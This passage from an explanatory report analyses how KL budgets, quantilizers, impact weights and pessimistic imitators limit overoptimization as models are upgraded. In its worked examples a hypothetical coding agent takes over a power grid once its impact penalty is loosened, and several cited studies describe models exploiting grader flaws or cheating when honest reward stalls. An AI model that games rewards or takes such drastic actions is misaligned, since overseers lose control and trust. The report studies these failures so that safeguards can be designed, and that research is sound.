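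With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which the researchers think was probably the best available reward. The teacher used much of its budget on its first few silences. After that, silence was the natural continuation of the conversation, so it used almost no more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of its budget on silence, with moderate success.

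Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the trained policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitated.

Doubling the conversation length from 256 to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token but did not reduce the share of empty replies, which stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A company that tracked only divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

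GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the conversation from the agent with the larger budget, treating the base model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

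The experiment is evidence that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, since the researchers say that being optimal is not what makes silence simple. They also used only one base model, so the results don't show whether a stronger one would be easier or harder to push into such a pattern.

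### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed earlier for imitation learning. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its candidate models of the person it imitates. The pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible candidate gives it.

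Suppose three equally plausible models of a researcher give a 3%, 1% and 0% probability that she will invent a citation. An imitator that averages the models gives an invented citation a probability of 1.3%, so an optimizer with a KL budget of 4.3 nats can make it certain. A pessimistic imitator uses the lowest of the three probabilities for each action. It gives an invented citation zero probability, so an optimizer with any finite KL budget can't produce one. It gives an honest citation 97%, and the remaining 3% is the probability that it stops and asks the researcher what to do.

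A parameter α determines which candidates the imitator keeps as plausible. The imitator ranks its candidates from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. If the candidate that matches the person's true behaviour starts with weight w, setting α below δ · w keeps it in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. With w = 0.001 and a 1% risk of failure, α has to be below 0.00001.

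If the true behaviour stays in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's density ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as its ratio to the person, so a KL budget that keeps a policy within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the person.

More training data hardly raises the safe budget for the averaging imitator, but it makes the pessimistic imitator ask for help less often, as the plausible candidates come to agree. The pessimistic imitator's guarantee holds from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum over time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite, so that probability tends to zero.

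The proposal has several costs.

- Nobody knows how to compute the imitator at a realistic scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of candidates, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.
- A person has to be available to answer. If the plausible candidates disagree about everything, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero and no policy can stay within the budget.
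- The agent stays close to human behaviour, which may cap its performance. Cohen and colleagues hope for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" but offer no route to the best possible one.

The guarantee also depends on the behavior of the people who provide the demonstrations. If they sometimes take the harmful action, the imitator may give it some probability too, and a policy within the KL budget can make that action more likely.

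### Reluctance against competence

Whether a stronger base model makes the same KL budget safer depends on how likely the model is to start a harmful plan and how likely it is to succeed once it starts. The product of these two probabilities is the base probability of a successful harmful plan. Better training may make the model less likely to start, so an optimizer needs more nats of KL divergence to make a successful harmful plan likely. Greater competence makes the model more likely to succeed, so the optimizer needs fewer.

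Suppose the old base model tries to take over the grid in one session out of 1,000 and succeeds once in a trillion attempts. Making the takeover certain requires 34.5 nats of KL. The new model tries in only one session out of a million, but it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so the requirement falls to 23 nats. To keep it at 34.5, the new model would have to try only once in 100 billion sessions.

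Improving reliability can reduce the KL a plan requires only so far, because the chance of success can't exceed 1, whereas the rate of attempts can keep falling. Improving each of 20 steps from 63% to 99% reliability lowers the required KL by another 9 nats, and perfect reliability would lower it by only 0.2 more. From that point on, each tenfold drop in the rate of attempts raises the required KL by 2.3 nats, with almost no further gain in reliability to offset it. A model that can already carry out a plan reliably therefore becomes safer in that respect as it attempts the plan less often. But high reliability also brings longer plans within reach. At 99% reliability per step, a 1,000-step plan requires 10 nats beyond those needed to start it.

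*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence that how well a model understands the flaws in its grading program and how often it exploits them can change separately. In one environment, both measures were higher for a model with 14 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion, with understanding rising from 0.62 to 0.78 and hacking from 0.48 to 0.65. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences appeared to increase their understanding of the flaws, while their safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. If a proxy rewards the exploit, further optimization can remove that restraint, and the KL budget then only has to be large enough for the model to start exploiting the flaw.

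The company can estimate competence by prompting a new base model to attempt harmful plans in a sealed test environment. Reluctance is much harder to estimate, because the company would need millions of test sessions to see a plan that the model starts once in a million sessions.

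## Does the setting have to be retuned with every gain in capability?

A company that upgrades its research assistant several times a year needs to know which upgrades call for a new setting. That depends on the setting and on what has improved. In the table, "remeasure" means the number can stay the same only if new tests show it still limits harm enough.

| Setting | Stronger search | Wider reach | New base model |
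|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget K | No for the worst case, which is the same for every optimizer; unknown for average quality | Remeasure: new tools let the same outputs do more harm | Yes: the set of permitted policies moves |
| KL penalty β | Yes, unless the proxy reward has an upper limit: larger gains justify more divergence | Yes: the agent may expect more reward from harmful plans | Yes: harmful plans may start out more likely |
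| Quantile q | No: no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely | Remeasure if new tools change the harm the base policy does | Remeasure: the guarantee is a multiple of the new model's harm |
| Impact weight λ | Yes, if the search finds a catastrophe with a lower measured impact | Yes: catastrophes may look cheaper, or ordinary work more dangerous | Yes, if the model predicts its own impact |
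| Pessimism margin m | Yes for a constant margin, no for a uniform bound | Yes: the margin may not cover errors on new options | Remeasure: the reward model may misjudge unfamiliar answers |

The quantile needs the least retuning. The KL penalty needs the most, because Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable β exists for some proxy, and any of the three changes can make that β unsuitable.

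### A budget that follows the feedback

Designers usually choose a KL budget to get the best average answers, not to limit the worst case. For that purpose, Aouad and colleagues give the most explicit rule for changing the budget, and it depends on the amount of feedback rather than the optimizer's capability.

Their model has a large collection of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers admissible. Before anyone knows the prompt, raters compare M pairs of answers. The base policy picks an admissible answer without knowing anything about its reward. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average divergence from the base policy can be at most K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain in true reward is at most

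σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the Gaussian bound that follows from the entropy inequality. The part with M comes from counting answers.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible for a given prompt.
2. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward.
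3. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which is roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average.

If the company has 300,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the second limit is 8.7 nats, which allows a gain of at most 4.2σ. Raising the budget above 8.7 nats can't increase this maximum.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to the bound. Raters compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K admissible answers from this set at random and returns the highest-ranked one. Picking the best of s answers uses at most ln s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. If raters make random mistakes, ranking answers by the share of comparisons each one wins works almost as well once the set is large enough.

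The policy's gain follows the same formula, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). For a fixed p and very large M and K, the two formulas differ by a factor of at most √2, but at realistic sizes they can give quite different budgets. In the company's case, the constructed policy stops improving at about 2 nats, so the theory doesn't determine whether the best budget is closer to 2 or to 8.7.

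Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow in step with ln(pM), because a slower increase would miss possible improvements and a faster one would risk overoptimization. Their theorem supports the claim about missed improvements better than the claim about risk. The proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so a gain in the proxy is, on average, an equal gain in true reward. An excessive budget there brings no benefit but does no harm. Gao and colleagues found that real reward models have errors that make answers worse, but the theorem doesn't identify the budget at which those errors start to dominate.

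The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets covered more prompts. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average true reward reached with each proxy at any n.

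For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward. A line in M explained 57% and a line in √M 80%, so the returns to more feedback clearly diminish. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is nearly linear in ln M. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M when the labels were clean. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. Reweighting answers exponentially, as in the best policy under a KL penalty, gave similar results.

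These experiments test how the peak reward grows with M, but not how the best budget does. The researchers did not fit the location of the peak, so the recommendation for K is based on the theory. They also found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. They list tests with human preferences and with policy training as future work.

### What the feedback rule leaves out

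The rule also leaves out rare, enormous losses, because it concerns average gains when true rewards are Gaussian. Suppose the company has a budget of 5 nats and collects ten times as many comparisons, which would justify 7.3 nats under the rule. If the proxy ranks a one-in-a-million catastrophe highest, the larger budget raises the highest allowed probability of that catastrophe from 41% to 58%.

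More feedback might teach the reward model to score the catastrophe low, but raters would hardly ever see it. A set of 300,000 comparisons covers up to 600,000 answers, so the expected number of one-in-a-million answers is at most 0.6, or six with ten times the data. The company would do better to write examples of the catastrophe and have raters compare them with ordinary answers, but it can only do this for catastrophes it has thought of.

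The formula has no term for a better base model either. If the company switches base models but keeps its old comparisons, the new model's answers will differ from the ones raters saw. A lower p is one way to represent this, since fewer of the compared answers are now relevant. If only a tenth are still relevant, the budget should fall by 2.3 nats, even though the company may see a better model as a reason to raise it.

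### Lowering an impact weight in small steps

Turner's procedure for the impact weight λ starts with a very cautious setting and relaxes it until the agent does something useful. It relies on the α-buffer between satisfactory and catastrophic plans, and it works under four conditions.

1. The starting λ allows only trivial effects. The buffer is a ratio, so knowing its size doesn't tell designers where to start. Turner suggests using the impact of making one paperclip as a unit. Since the penalty caps impact at 1/λ, setting 1/λ to the impact of one paperclip keeps the agent from doing anything more drastic than that.
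2. Each step is smaller than the buffer. If λ can fall by a factor of 13.5 between the first useful plan and the first catastrophe, a step that divides λ by 20 could skip the useful range entirely.
3. The designers recognize a satisfactory result and stop there. If they keep lowering λ, the agent eventually behaves like an ordinary maximizer.
4. The agent's knowledge and abilities don't change during the process.

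Turner suggests increasing 1/λ by one paperclip's impact at a time. The first step doubles 1/λ and each later step increases it by a smaller factor, so a buffer of a factor of two is enough. But if fixing the scheduling software has a million times the impact of a paperclip and a utility of 0.6, the company would need about 1.7 million steps. Halving λ each time would take 21 steps and need the same buffer.

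The coding agent shows what can happen when the fourth condition fails. At λ = 0.7, the software fix, with a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1, is worth −0.1, so the agent does nothing. The company plans to halve λ to 0.35, where the fix would be worth 0.25, but first installs a better model. The new model can find a plan to take over the grid, with a utility of 1 and a measured impact of 1.6. At λ = 0.7 this plan is worth −0.12, so the agent still does nothing. At 0.35 it is worth 0.44, and the agent takes over the grid. The test before the last step did not reveal the danger, because both versions of the agent did nothing.

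The company could return to the most cautious setting after each upgrade, then lower λ while keeping the agent's knowledge and tools frozen. That would protect it if the upgrade shrank the buffer, but not if the upgrade eliminated it. In this example, the takeover becomes worthwhile when λ falls below 0.625 and the software fix only below 0.6, so the agent would go from doing nothing to taking over the grid no matter how small the steps. The company also can't freeze the knowledge of an agent that learns while it works. If it had safely settled on λ = 0.3, the agent could later discover the takeover and carry it out without any change to the setting.

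Loosening a KL budget in small steps may also fail, because any budget large enough to be useful may already be unsafe. Raising the mean of a Gaussian score by one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats. With that budget, a catastrophe that occurs in one in a million of the reference policy's outputs could occur in 5% of the optimized policy's outputs.

### Adjusting β automatically

An algorithm can retune a KL penalty during training. The designers choose a target divergence. After each batch, the algorithm measures the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, then raises the penalty coefficient β if the divergence is above the target and lowers it if the divergence is below.

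Suppose the target is 1 nat, the base policy produces catastrophic outputs one time in a million, and those outputs score g points more than ordinary ones. The algorithm would settle at the β in the third column.

| Proxy gain g | Catastrophe probability at fixed β = 1 | β that gives 1 nat | Catastrophe probability at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.43 | 0.095 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.095 |
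| 20 | 0.998 | 1.7 | 0.095 |

The adjustment helps against a strong optimizer but makes a weak one more dangerous, because the algorithm lowers β until the policy reaches the target. A company could avoid this by preventing the algorithm from lowering β below 1. The probability would then be 0.00015 in the first row and 0.095 in the others.

The β that the algorithm settles on can also alert the company to unusual outputs. If the proxy reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the policy reaches 2 nats at a β of 0.5. If an improved training algorithm needs a β of 2 to stay at 2 nats, it has found outputs that score much higher than a Gaussian would predict. The company could check that the reward model's scale hasn't changed, then investigate these outputs before they cause harm.

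Designers still have to choose the target divergence when the adjustment is automatic, and a new base model changes which policies are within that target. The algorithm also keeps only the average divergence at the target, so the policy could concentrate its changes on a few prompts.

Other methods adjust β based on something other than divergence. *expo* (2026) strengthens the penalty when the policy solves more of the problems in a batch and weakens it when the policy solves fewer, so that it can explore where it needs to. This seems reasonable if the score is reliable. If the score is a flawed proxy, the penalty weakens when honest work isn't succeeding, and in *Countdown-Code* two small models began to cheat when their true reward stopped improving.

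Ackermann and colleagues compared a planned decrease in β with resetting the reference policy. Dividing β by the current training round number worked notably better than keeping β fixed, but not as well as resets. Their explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas lowering β with the original reference doesn't.

Resetting the reference policy makes the total distance from the original model harder to control. If each round shifts a Gaussian score by two standard deviations, the policy diverges from the latest reference by 2 nats. After five rounds in the same direction, it is ten standard deviations, or 50 nats, from the original model. A company that resets its reference should therefore also measure the divergence from the original model.

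Resetting the reference doesn't guarantee stable training with a fixed β either. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments that continued training from the best model so far and used that model as the reference. At β = 0.1, the model improved briefly and then became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged good and bad changes alike.

### What developers have done with the KL term

Many developers who train reasoning models with GRPO have dropped its KL penalty. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero, SRPO and MiMo left it out, as *DAPO* did, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it, and both groups reported good results. Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the KL divergence soon fell almost to zero and accuracy on a maths competition stopped improving, so the developers trained without it.

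Developers who drop the KL penalty do so mostly for practical reasons. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, says the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so running a second copy of the model to measure divergence wasn't worthwhile. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty because the second copy did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, also omits it from the main training runs, although a pilot study confirmed that KL terms reduce how far the policy moves.

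Other developers have found that they need the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model also learned to exploit the reward by leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers just contained extra formatting tags. *Scaling Up RL* is unusual in citing protection against misleading reward signals as one reason for keeping the penalty.

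*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a setting that varies by task. It reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. The model was trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage, with rules to check the reasoning and agent tasks and a reward model to grade the general requests. The report gives performance as the reason for varying the setting, but a developer worried about overoptimization would also want a different limit for each kind of task, since a rule-based check leaves less room for error than a reward model's score.

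The DeepSeek developers also corrected how they estimate the KL divergence. The earlier estimator could give enormous weight to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, which made training unstable. The same β can therefore have a different effect with a different estimator, so developers can't simply copy a coefficient from another team's report.

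None of these reports gives greater optimizer capability as a reason to tighten the limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without correcting the proxy. The paper favors correcting the reward itself. Correction is sensible where designers can find the errors, but a hedge is most valuable against errors they haven't found.

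### Retuning without waiting for a failure

Retuning seems to require evidence that the old setting has failed, and nobody can safely collect that evidence when failure means a catastrophe. Loosening a limit until something went wrong would cause at least one disaster. Turner's procedure avoids this because the designers stop loosening the limit at the first useful plan. But it depends on a lower bound on the impact of every catastrophe, and tests of an idle agent can't provide one.

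The company can do some retuning before it deploys the new system, without evidence of harm. It can rescale β to match a new reward model, lower a per-token limit for longer sessions, and raise the pessimism margin if the assistant will compare more answers.

Testers can sometimes estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the probabilities of its steps. For the 20-step grid takeover, they can measure how often the base model gets each step right and multiply the results, which gives probabilities far too small to measure directly. This method assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely, and it doesn't measure how often the model would start such a plan.

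When the evidence is missing, the company can tighten the setting. A smaller KL budget permits only policies that the larger one already permitted, so tightening it can't make the worst case worse. Raising the quantile can't either, because it lowers the cap on every density ratio. But raising the impact weight λ can, because the agent may give up useful work and choose a catastrophe with a low measured impact, as the coding agent did when it built a helper.

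A cautious rule for KL budgets and quantiles would therefore be to tighten the limit after every upgrade and loosen it only when tests of the new system support it. However, cutting a KL budget from 8 nats to 2 halves the largest possible gain in a Gaussian score, and a company that does this may be competing with developers who have no KL limit.
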